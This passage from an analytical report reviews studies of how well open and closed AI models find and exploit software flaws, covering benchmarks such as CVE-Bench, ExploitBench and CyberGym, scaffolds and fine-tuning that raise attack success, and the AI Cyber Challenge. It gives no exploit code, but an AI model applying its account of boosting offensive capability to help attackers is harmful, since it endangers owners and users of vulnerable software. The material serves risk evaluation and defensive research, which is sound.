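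OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss remained clearly below its "High" risk level for cybersecurity and that releasing it added little risk, and the study contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second has less support where hacking is concerned. The researchers compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 only on biology tests. In cybersecurity they compared it only with o3, so the results don't show whether gpt-oss gave attackers something better than what they could already download. The cyber range scores don't show this either, because every model scored zero and small differences in ability would not appear.

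OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since it wanted to release the model, and a developer hoping for a reassuring answer might not try very hard. Wallace and colleagues seem to have tried fairly hard, but they acknowledge that their scaffold was simple and that their collection of exercises was small and contained no undiscovered flaws in real software.

### Reconciling the cheap gain with the expensive failure

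Wei and colleagues improved one open model by 40% with $36, while a simulated attacker with millions of dollars barely improved another, but the two experiments started with different models and measured different things. Wei and colleagues began with a model that OpenAI's researchers would have considered poorly prepared for agent work, so simple fixes could help a lot. They also counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Their tasks were easy, and DeepSeek-V3, without any improvement, did about as well on InterCode in one attempt as their improved model.

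In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, which used a different scaffold, the same Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 68% on InterCode but only 4.7% on NYU CTF Bench and 10% on Cybench. Repeated attempts would raise these scores too, as Wei and colleagues found, except on tasks where the model's chance of success is practically zero. A 40% gain on 36 school exercises shows that the released version's score understates what an attacker can get from the model, but not that $36 can turn a weak model into a strong one.

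OpenAI's finding that further training added little applies to only one model, which had already had a lot of it. Zhuo and colleagues got clear gains from models that had had less. So the room for improvement probably depends mostly on how much training the developer has already done, which outsiders usually don't know.

An attacker may gain more by changing the software around a model than by changing its weights. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes a scaffold in which several copies of an open model work in parallel to exploit a flaw. With unaltered GLM-5.2, the scaffold solved 97.5% of Cybench in one attempt per task. On ExploitGym, a much harder set of exploitation tasks, it solved 79 of 225 tasks with GLM-5.2 and 157 of 485 with GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the same models solved 39 and 130 tasks on the full set, according to published results.

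The new scaffold and Claude Code attempted different numbers of tasks, so the comparison probably understates the improvement. If the 225 tasks are part of the full set, Claude Code solved at most 39 of them with GLM-5.2, about half as many as the new scaffold. The gain with GLM-5.3 was smaller, at least 21% by the same reasoning. Differences in spending or in the number of attempts could still explain part of either gain.

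Changing the scaffold does not require the weights, so people can do it with closed models too, as long as the developer's filters let the requests through. With an open model, the developer can't block the requests. AISI says it made no special effort to tune its setup to the open models it tested, and that its results therefore probably understate their abilities slightly. A slight understatement is more consistent with OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss than with the doubling with GLM-5.2.

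Waiting for a better release has so far helped attackers more than either kind of modification. The training in Zhuo and colleagues' study raised a Cybench score by at most 12.5 points, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 60 points higher than Qwen3-Coder, though longer attempts may account for some of the difference.

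## Exploiting known flaws in websites and software

Flaws in real software are accidental, and exploiting one usually means exploring a much larger program than those in hacking exercises. Researchers test whether models can do this by running flawed software on isolated machines, where attacks harm nobody. In two studies from early 2024, eight open models attempted 30 flaws and exploited none. Open models from 2026 do much better on web applications, but in July the strongest one still could not complete an exploit against the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser.

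### Two studies of GPT-4 and eight open models

A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign ran both 2024 studies. In February, Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested ten models on isolated websites with 15 flaws, some easy and some that required combining two attacks (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, 2024). Each model worked as an agent, and the GPT-4 agent had a browser, a command line and six public documents about web attacks. The researchers did not tell the agent which flaw a site had. It had ten minutes to reach a goal, such as stealing private user data, and five attempts at each flaw.

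In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024), the group tested the same ten models on 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws in real software that are public but not yet patched on the target. Fourteen came from the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. The other was a database attack, and thieves had used a form of it to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. This time the agent received the public description of each flaw, and the researchers judged by hand whether an exploit had worked.

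| Tested | Websites, five attempts | Websites, per attempt | One-day flaws, five attempts | One-day flaws, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 42.7% | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 40.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 2.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Each of eight open models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two vulnerability scanners | Not tested | Not tested | 0 | Not given |

The eight open models included Llama 2 in three sizes and Mixtral 8x7B, and four had only 7 billion parameters. In the website study, many of them failed because they couldn't operate the tools, so these failures are weak evidence about how much they knew about hacking. The exception was OpenChat 3.5, one of the smallest, which used its tools properly and attempted the right kind of attack 25.3% of the time. None of those attempts succeeded because it did not learn from the websites' responses.

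The setup also favored GPT-4. OpenAI's models ran on the company's own service for building agents, which handles tools and memory, and the researchers also used that service for the planning step. The open models ran on a general-purpose framework. Even GPT-4's success rate on the websites fell to 13% without the documents and the detailed instructions.

Fang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on about 50 real websites that looked old and poorly maintained. It found a flaw in one site, which held no personal information. The laboratory result of 73% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the agent would succeed against websites in general, most of which may not have a flaw it could find.

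### Were the exploits already public?

When the researchers withheld the descriptions of the one-day vulnerabilities, GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7%, or one flaw of 15. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, but their data only partly support this. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. The descriptions may therefore have helped it exploit the flaws as well as find them.

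Five cases are too few to be sure. The agent may also have identified the right flaw in only one of its five attempts at each case, leaving it a single chance at the exploit. At its usual success rate of 40% per attempt, it would then have succeeded in about two of the five cases, which is hardly different from one.

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, offered another explanation for why the descriptions helped so much. The agent could search the web, and a description would have told it what to search for. He found published exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long. The US government's vulnerability database linked to each of them, and the link was often the first search result. He thought GPT-4 had mostly combined existing material.

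Fang and colleagues had taken one precaution against copying. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those. The model therefore probably hadn't memorized the exploits, but the agent could still have looked them up. Rohlf tried one flaw himself, giving GPT-4 only the description and no web access. It failed because the description lacked a technical detail that the published exploits contained. One attempt proves little, but running all 15 flaws without web access would have been an easy way to test his explanation.

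Logs of what the agent did would also have settled the question, but the researchers did not publish them. At OpenAI's request, they offered their prompts only to people who asked. Withholding prompts from the public can be a reasonable precaution, but here it left outsiders unable to check the paper's most widely discussed claim, and Rohlf thought that publication would not have endangered anyone. Wan and colleagues cited both the possible copying and the unreleased material when they explained why they were publishing the automated tests they used on Llama 3.

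If Rohlf is right, the agent's advantage over a search engine was mainly that it saved time and labor. Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80 with GPT-4, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. But an expert who could copy a short published exploit might need much less than half an hour, so the model's cost advantage could be smaller or nonexistent.

The objection is less reassuring for the owner of an unpatched website, because a copied exploit does the same damage as an original one. It also makes the open models' failure to exploit the flaws more striking if their version of the agent could search the web too, since exploit code for most of the flaws was already public.

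### The scanners could not have won

The abstract of the April study compares GPT-4's 87% with the 0% of two scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, which professional testers use to look for weaknesses. This makes GPT-4 look better than existing tools, but the scanners could not have matched it. Fang and colleagues point out that the scanners cannot exploit flaws autonomously. The researchers also could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, which were in software the scanners don't handle, such as Python packages.

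The scanners' failure to detect a flaw is informative only where they could run. In those cases, an attacker relying on the scanners alone would have missed flaws that GPT-4 could exploit. However, GPT-4 had a description of the flaw, and the scanners were designed to search without one. The study did not include the fairer baseline of a person using Metasploit with the same description.

Models can also work with existing tools. In a later test by some of the same researchers, described in the section on web applications, one group of agents had a free program that automatically tests websites for database flaws. When the group had no description of the flaw, stealing data from a database made up 68% of its successes, compared with none of a general-purpose agent's. The free program, which predates these agents, probably accounts for much of the group's success.

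### What zero out of 15 rules out

An open model that failed on all 15 one-day vulnerabilities might still succeed on some flaws of the same kind. If its true chance of exploiting a flaw within five attempts is *p*, and the flaws are independent, it will fail on all 15 with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05¹ᐟ¹⁵ ≈ 18%

A model with a true success rate of 18% would therefore score zero in one in 20 such studies, and a model with a rate of 10% would do so in about one in five. The result rules out rates well above 18% but is compatible with any lower rate, including rates high enough to be useful against many targets.

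The same eight models also failed on all 15 websites. Treating the two studies as one test of 30 flaws lowers the upper limit on the success rate to about 10%. But this is valid only if the flaws are similar, and one study used websites set up for the test while the other used real software.

The difference between GPT-4 and the open models is much too large to be due to chance. GPT-4 succeeded on 13 of 15 flaws, so its true success rate on such flaws is probably between 60% and 98%. But the difference between GPT-3.5 and the open models is small enough that it could be chance, since GPT-3.5 exploited only one more website flaw than they did and exploited none in the April study. Fang and colleagues nevertheless describe the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 to the open models as a "scaling law".

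These calculations also assume that the 15 flaws are a random sample, which they are not. The researchers chose open-source software whose flaws they could reproduce, and Rohlf suspects that easily reproduced flaws are also easy to exploit. The 18% limit applies to flaws like these and could be lower for flaws in general.

### Small programs without tools

In Meta's CyberSecEval 3, an open model clearly outperformed a closed one at this kind of work for the first time. Each task asked the model for an input that would trigger a deliberate weakness in a small program, written in a language such as C++, Python or JavaScript. Some tasks involved database queries and others involved corrupting a program's memory. Wan and colleagues report that Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 23% in the summary and by 22% in the results section. They don't state whether these figures are percentage points or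 relative increases, which makes a large difference if the scores are low.

The models received a single prompt and no tools, so they couldn't run the program, look at the result and try again. This probably helps explain why an open model did so well. Agents in the Illinois studies did better if they could use tools and adapt to a website's responses, and most open models failed at this. Llama 3 405B was also much larger and newer than any open model in those studies, so the task was not the only difference.

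Meta generated the programs for these tasks automatically for the previous version of the suite, so a model was unlikely to have seen them with their solutions. But a program of a few dozen lines is very different from a real application. Google researchers had also shown that models do significantly better on such tasks when they have tools and can work in several steps, so the scores understate what an attacker could achieve. Wan and colleagues called the result incremental progress, which seems about right given the model's failures against a real Windows machine.

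### Critical flaws in web applications

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test from the Illinois group that addressed some of the weaknesses of its earlier work. It contains 40 flaws in free web applications, including online shops, mail servers and tools for managing websites. All 40 were rated "critical" in severity and became public within a six-week period in May and June 2024. The researchers wrote a working exploit for each one to confirm that the flaw could be exploited, which took 5 to 24 hours per flaw.

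An agent succeeds if it does any one of eight kinds of damage, such as making the site unresponsive, changing its database or logging in as the administrator. A program on the target checks for each kind. The agents had either a general description of the flaw or no description.

Zhu and colleagues tested only a closed model, GPT-4o, with three scaffolds. According to their results section, the best scaffold exploited 13% of the flaws without the description and 25% with it, in five attempts. Their introduction instead gives 13% as the best result with the description. The Cybench agent, which was designed for hacking exercises, exploited one of 40 flaws (2.5%) with the description.

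Even the higher figure of 25% is far below the 87% that GPT-4 reached a year earlier on the 15 one-day vulnerabilities. Much of the gap may be due to harder flaws in the new test. That test also stopped each attempt after 30 steps, while GPT-4 needed more than 30 actions on average for three of the 13 flaws it exploited in the earlier study. The earlier agent's access to published exploits could explain some of the rest.

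Agents can succeed in CVE-Bench by exploiting a flaw other than the one they were given. In a payroll program, one agent ignored the described flaw and got in through an easier one in the login form. The same agent did slightly better over five attempts without a description, apparently because descriptions sometimes pointed it toward a harder flaw. Counting these successes is sensible because any way in is good enough for an attacker, but the results then mix exploiting known flaws with finding unreported ones.

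*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested four open models on a later version of CVE-Bench. It used a plain agent that attempted each flaw 16 times, and a scaffold that revised its own instructions and tools after each failure, for up to 16 attempts.

| Open model | Description given: one attempt | 16 attempts | Self-revising scaffold | No description: one attempt | 16 attempts | Self-revising scaffold |
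|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.1% | 37.5% | 45.0% | 18.3% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 15.8% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 13.4% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.9% | 27.5% | 32.5% | 13.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8% | 27.5% | 32.5% | 14.7% | 15.0% | 32.5% |

With the description, the plain agent exploited between 24% and 35% of the flaws in four attempts, roughly what GPT-4o had achieved in five. The open models had therefore probably caught up with a closed model from 2024, although the comparison is approximate because the versions of the test differed. Fan and colleagues did not test a closed model alongside them, so the table does not show how far open models were behind the best closed models of 2026.

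Retrying helped little when the model had no description. Three of the four models gained less than three percentage points between the first attempt and the sixteenth, which suggests that they failed in the same way each time. The self-revising scaffold did better because its attempts differed. It raised Qwen3-235B's score from 15.0% to 32.5%. The percentages are based on very few flaws, however, and this gain is seven more flaws out of 40.

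Sixteen attempts on a live website would attract attention, but all the applications in CVE-Bench are free to download, so an attacker could practice on a private copy first.

BountyBench, another set of tasks based on real web applications, uses 40 flaws from 25 systems for which companies had paid a reward. According to *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), BountyBench tests finding, exploiting and repairing a flaw as separate tasks. This avoids the ambiguity in the payroll example, and the repair task measures a skill useful to defenders that the other tests in this section leave out. According to Fan and colleagues, BountyBench also expresses performance in money, in line with real reward programs. This gives an unusually concrete measure of what a model's work is worth, although companies pay for a flaw's severity, not for how hard it is to exploit.

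### How far an exploit gets

CVE-Bench and BountyBench count each task as a success or a failure. This is often adequate for websites, because one successful request may be enough to steal the data. Attacks on a web browser take many steps, and a model that crashes the browser may still be far from controlling the computer. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to measure how far a model gets.

The benchmark contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript and WebAssembly code in web pages. All 41 became known in 2024 or later. V8 is also part of Microsoft's Edge browser and runs on billions of devices. It is hard to exploit because it has several layers of defense, and Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw like these. For each flaw, the model receives a short description and the patch that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build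 an exploit with V8's usual defenses switched on.

Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 milestones, in five stages. The model has to

1. make V8 run the code that the patch repaired (2 milestones);
2. trigger the flaw, for example by causing a crash (3);
3. gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such attacks (4);
4. read or change memory outside the sandbox (5);
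5. take control of what the program does next, ending in arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program (2).

Software checks each milestone, so no person or other model has to judge the result. For example, an exploit proves that it can read memory by returning a random number that the grader has just placed there. This partly addresses the copying problem that Rohlf raised about the 2024 study. In the main tests, 429 submissions earned nothing because they contained fixed memory addresses, and the grader changes the addresses each time. A model can still remember a published technique and rebuild the exploit itself, and Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled this out.

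They ran nine models three times on each flaw and counted the best result. For six of the models, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached at least one milestone in a given stage.

| Model | Ran the repaired code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
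| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (MiniMax) | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first stage measures little because the patch shows the model where the flaw is and often includes a test that helps trigger it. The three models from Chinese developers, which also publish open-weight models, could often trigger a flaw but almost never got further. The best publicly available closed models got one stage further on about a third of the flaws but did not get past the sandbox.

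Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, was the only model to complete exploits in this test. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw once, when it ran in OpenAI's own coding program. That success cost $17.80, so something other than price kept other attackers from doing the same.

More turns would probably not have helped the weaker models much. Failed runs didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit, and Lee and Brumley conclude that the models lacked the necessary reasoning. Reminding models during the run to keep working and submit partial results helped Kimi K2.6, which got some control inside the sandbox on three flaws instead of none, but hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro, which dropped from 16 flaws to 8.

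Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits that achieved code execution from 18 recent Firefox security patches. Anthropic was testing its own model, but the 44% success rate matches the 18 of 41 that outside researchers found in V8. The result matters for one-day vulnerabilities because users are exposed until they install a patch, and writing an exploit used to take a long time. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

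### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on the same flaws

In July 2026, the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench in their joint evaluation of Kimi K3. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open model in cybersecurity, scored 24%. The leading US closed models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

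The caption of the institutes' chart calls the score a "success rate", but K3 scored 32% without completing any exploit, so the score must include credit for earlier milestones. UK AISI and CAISI don't explain how they calculated it. If the score is the share of the 16 milestones that a model reached, a model that only ran the repaired code every time would score 12.5%, and one that also triggered every flaw in all three ways would score 31%. K3's 32% would then be better read as a good record at triggering flaws than as getting a third of the way to a working attack.

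By the same calculation as for the 2024 studies, K3's zero successes on 41 flaws limit its true success rate to about 7%, so chance can't explain the gap between K3 and the leading closed models, whose rate was 49%. The difference between K3 and GLM-5.2 helps attackers only if the milestones K3 reached are useful by themselves. A crash can be enough to disrupt a service, but taking over a computer requires the last stage.

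GLM-5.2 completed no exploit in this test either, although with the right scaffold it had solved many of the ExploitGym tasks it tried. The two results are compatible because ExploitGym includes many ordinary programs as well as V8 and the Linux kernel, and it accepts any route to running code. According to Lee and Brumley, its default settings also switch off defenses such as V8's sandbox, which most models in their own test failed to get past. Open models can therefore turn some flaws into working exploits when the target is easier or has fewer defenses.

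The institutes ran the closed models with system-level safeguards turned off, so an ordinary customer who asked for a browser exploit would probably get much less than the 76% suggests.

The Decoder suggests that K3's training might explain its weakness at exploits. A US official had accused Moonshot AI of training K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model, and those answers would contain little about advanced attacks because Anthropic's filters block requests for them. This explanation is a conjecture based on an allegation. A simpler one is that almost every model had difficulty finishing a browser exploit until very recently. In May, the public versions of the best closed models also failed, although they had not learned from Anthropic's filtered answers.

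ExploitBench also leaves out the work that follows a successful exploit. A real attacker has to make the exploit work on computers whose exact version of Chrome is unknown, deliver it, and avoid security software. Lee and Brumley warn against reading their scores as the rate of successful attacks. But many attacks don't need a browser exploit. In the same evaluation, K3 completed a simulated intrusion into a company network in one of ten attempts, because the network's builders had left easier ways through it.

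## Finding unknown flaws: open models against analyzers and fuzzers

In most of the exploit experiments, the agent received a description of the flaw, and GPT-4 did far worse without one. Anyone looking for an unreported flaw has to search a whole program. Static analyzers and fuzzers, automated tools that programmers already use for this, are the natural baseline for a model. In 2024, open models were poor at judging code by themselves, but one almost matched GPT-4 when paired with an analyzer.

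### What analyzers and fuzzers miss

A static analyzer reads a program's code without running it and reports places that look risky. Some analyzers, such as Semgrep, match the code against a list of rules, as *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) describes. CodeQL, a widely used analyzer from GitHub, can also trace data through a program. It looks for a path with no safety check between a "source", where outside input enters, and a "sink", where that input could do damage (for example, by becoming part of a system command).

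CodeQL's tracing works on projects with millions of lines, but it misses a flaw if nobody has marked the relevant library function as a source or a sink. It also raises many false alarms, partly because it can't determine whether an attacker could use a given path. According to *ARQ* (2026), this kind of tracing covers only some types of flaw, and most types in C and C++ depend on how a program handles memory, which it doesn't capture.

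A fuzzer runs a program on generated inputs to try to make it crash, and programmers usually add checks that force a crash when the program misuses memory. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so fuzzers raise few false alarms. But they miss flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a website showing one customer's orders to another, and they often fail to reach code that runs only when the input has a complicated format.

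Fuzzing can also be slow. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that fuzzers take a median of 324 days to reveal a flaw in projects covered by OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. It also reports that OSS-Fuzz has found more than 13,000 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects since 2016.

### Why rare flaws make detection hard

Recall is the share of real flaws that a tool flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound code that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, and it determines how much of a reviewer's time the tool wastes.

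Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (short, self-contained pieces of code), and 1% of them are flawed. A tool with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags 80 of the 100 flawed functions and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 80 of its 1,070 alarms are real, so its precision is about 7%, and a reviewer has to read about 13 alarms to find one flaw. In general,

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

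where *b* is the share of functions that are flawed (the base rate), *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. Because sound functions are so common, lowering *f* helps much more than raising *r*. With perfect recall, the precision in the example would rise only to 9%. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it would rise to 62%.

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is misleading here because a tool that called every function safe would be 99% accurate. Many researchers therefore report the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *r* as 2*Pr*/(*P* + *r*). The tool in the earlier example has an F1 of about 14%.

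### PrimeVul and open models judging single functions

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that earlier tests had overstated how well open models detect flaws. They trained each of five small models, with 60 million to 7 billion parameters, to label a function as flawed or safe. On BigVul, a popular dataset, the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 reached an F1 of 68.26%. But the researchers cite an earlier check by Chen and colleagues, in which only 25% of a sample of the functions that BigVul labeled as flawed really were. BigVul labels a function as flawed if a security fix changed it, but such fixes often change harmless code too. Also, 12.7% of the flawed functions in BigVul's test set were exact copies of functions in its training set.

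Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 flawed and 228,800 sound functions, with stricter labels and no duplicates. They trained the models on older code and tested them on newer code, as a real user would have to. StarCoder2 scored 3.09% on PrimeVul when trained on BigVul and 18.05% when trained on PrimeVul.

The test set has 695 flawed functions and 25,216 sound ones, so a program that labeled every function safe would be 97.3% accurate. None of the five open models was that accurate. Ding and colleagues also measured how many flaws a model misses when its false-positive rate is capped at 0.5%. Under that cap, StarCoder2 would have raised up to 126 false alarms, which might be a tolerable number to review, but it missed 90% of the flaws and caught about 72.

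In a further test, each model was given a flawed function and its repaired version, which were at least 80% identical. StarCoder2 labeled both correctly in 2.3% of the pairs and labeled both safe in 88.3%. GPT-4, a much larger closed model, did no better than random guessing on these pairs, so the failure was not specific to open models.

The models saw each function by itself, but a function's safety often depends on what the rest of the program passes to it. Ding and colleagues also compared the models with each other and not with an analyzer, so their results show that the models detected flaws poorly, but not that they did worse than existing tools. Newer open models still have trouble with incomplete code. In *SecCodePRM* (2026), gpt-oss-120b was fairly precise at flagging flawed fragments but had only moderate recall, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task did best.

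### IRIS and open models helping an analyzer

In *IRIS*, Li, Dutta and Naik (2024) gave the model a smaller job and left the search to CodeQL. Their system first lists the library functions a Java project calls and the inputs its own functions accept. The model labels which of these are sources and which are sinks, and can draw on the many uses of the same libraries it saw in training. CodeQL then traces every path between them, and the model checks the code around each path and discards the paths that seem harmless.

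The test used 120 Java projects, each with one publicly known flaw of one of four types. The projects averaged 300,000 lines of code. A flaw counted as found if at least one reported path ran through the code that the project's developers later repaired. The false discovery rate in the table is the share of reported paths that missed the repaired code, averaged over projects.

| Method | Flaws found, of 120 | False discovery rate |
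|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 27 | 90.0% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 (closed) | 55 | 84.8% |
| IRIS with GPT-3.5 (closed) | 47 | 90.4% |
| IRIS with Llama 3 70B | 54 | 91.0% |
| IRIS with DeepSeekCoder 7B | 52 | 95.4% |
| IRIS with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 47 | 92.4% |
| IRIS with Gemma 2 27B | 45 | 91.2% |
| IRIS with Llama 3 8B | 41 | 95.6% |

All five open models found at least 14 more flaws than CodeQL by itself, and Llama 3 70B found one fewer than GPT-4. Much of the gain came from code injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as code. CodeQL found none of the 21 code injection flaws, while GPT-4 found 8 and Llama 3 8B found 11.

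But the open models also raised more false alarms. A reviewer would read roughly 7 alarms for each real one with GPT-4, 10 with CodeQL alone, 11 with Llama 3 70B and 22 with DeepSeekCoder 7B. Small models tended to label too many functions as sources or sinks, which helped CodeQL find more real flaws but also produced more false alarms. They were also more likely to call a path dangerous when reviewing it, so the final filtering step made their results worse, while it improved those of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B.

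The true false alarm rates are probably lower, because an alarm about a real flaw that nobody had reported counted as false. Li and colleagues checked 50 of the GPT-4 system's alarms by hand and thought that 27 pointed to a possible way in for an attacker, which would make its false discovery rate 46%. They didn't check the open models' alarms this way. The test was also easier than a real search, because the researchers gave IRIS the type of flaw to look for in each project. When they ran IRIS with GPT-4 on the latest versions of 30 projects, it found four previously unknown flaws that CodeQL missed.

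### CyberGym and the flaws a fuzzer already found

CyberGym tests agents on 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, most of them written in C or C++, with a median of 387,491 lines of code. The agent receives the whole project's code and a short description of a flaw. It has to produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one, so false alarms don't count as successes.

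In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the flaws in CyberGym, the most of any model tested with extended reasoning switched off. On a subset of 300 flaws, GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% with minimal reasoning. The two large open models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, did worse than GPT-4.1, which reproduced about 9% of the flaws. Three open models with 32 billion parameters, which their developers had trained for ordinary software engineering, each reproduced at most 2.0%. The open-model scores are from 2025, and the developers of the Kimi and GLM series have since used CyberGym to test their newer models.

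Agents did best when a few bytes were enough to trigger the flaw. On the 66% of flaws that needed an input longer than 100 bytes, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only about 10% of the time.

CyberGym's main task doesn't measure the discovery of unknown flaws, because the agent gets a description of each flaw that roughly locates it. Without the description, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws. CyberGym also can't show that a model beats a fuzzer, because every flaw in it comes from OSS-Fuzz. A fuzzer would score 100% by definition, although it may have needed months of computing for each flaw.

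Wang and colleagues then ran agents on the current versions of 431 projects that OSS-Fuzz already supported, which is better evidence of what models add. GPT-4.1 found 7 unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. The agents had also accidentally found nine others while trying to reproduce known flaws, which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days. Fuzzers had been running on many of these projects for years without reporting these flaws. But the researchers used only closed models for the open-ended search, so it isn't known whether an open model would have found any of the 25.

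A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 flaws in 139 projects and also requires the agent to find the flaw and write a repair.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge divided the work

The largest test of models working with fuzzers is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams searched open-source C and Java software for about 143 hours without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in the software. They wrote most of these by hand, basing them on old flaws, so that the models could not have seen them in training. Teams earned points for an input that triggered a flaw and more points for a repair.

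*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the code of all seven systems and described how they split the work. A fuzzer starts from sample inputs and changes them at random, so it does better with good samples. Models read the code to work out what kind of input it expected, then wrote short programs to generate samples. When the fuzzer could not get past some part of the code, several teams had a model write an input that could.

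Five teams also had models pick out suspicious code and try to trigger the flaw directly. The model's failed attempts were often close to working, so teams passed them to the fuzzer to vary further. The fuzzer also recorded which parts of the code its inputs had reached, and a model could use that information to aim its next attempt. This combined the fuzzer's speed with the model's understanding of the code, and a crash showed whether either had found a flaw.

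Together the teams triggered 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer on the planted flaws and found 34, so the teams triggered at least 20 that this fuzzer missed.

The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The fuzzer ran only on the parts of each project that contained a flaw, for up to six hours in each of three runs, while the teams didn't know where to look. But 54 is the combined total of seven systems, and no single system found that many.

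The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 C flaws but only 4 of the 23 Java flaws. The teams' scores for triggering flaws suggest the same pattern.

| Team | Main approach to finding flaws | Points in C | Points in Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (1st overall) | Many methods at once | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| Trail of Bits (2nd) | Models only where ordinary tools fall short | 31.0 | 21.3 |
| Theori (3rd) | Mostly models | 22.7 | 31.6 |
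| 42-b3yond-6ug (6th) | Fuzzing, with models writing sample inputs | 49.1 | 21.1 |

The C scores are hard to interpret because the Trail of Bits and Theori systems stopped working partway through. Nearly all the Java flaws were found early, while most systems were still running, but Team Atlanta's system failed on a Java project that contained 7 of the 23 flaws. That failure may partly explain Theori's lead in Java. Still, Theori's leader told Infosecurity Magazine that its system would have worked without its non-AI parts.

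The final also provided evidence that AI beats conventional tools, at least for models combined with those tools. Wan and colleagues had remarked in 2024 that such evidence was lacking.

Open models played little part in the final. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams free credits for their closed models, and Theori mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. The partial exception was the winner, Team Atlanta, which wrote that it had decided to train both its own models and open-source ones further on code and past security fixes. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues, it was the only finalist to try such further-trained models, and it used them to retrieve the code needed for a repair. *ATLANTIS*, the team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), also discusses the custom models under repair, not under finding flaws.

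The free credits made closed models the obvious choice, so their dominance is not evidence that open models would have done worse. All seven teams agreed to publish their systems' code, so someone could rerun one of the systems with an open model on the same flaws.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. Another was a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, a related system, that gave an attacker full control of some machines. Anthropic released the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could repair important software before similar models became widely available.

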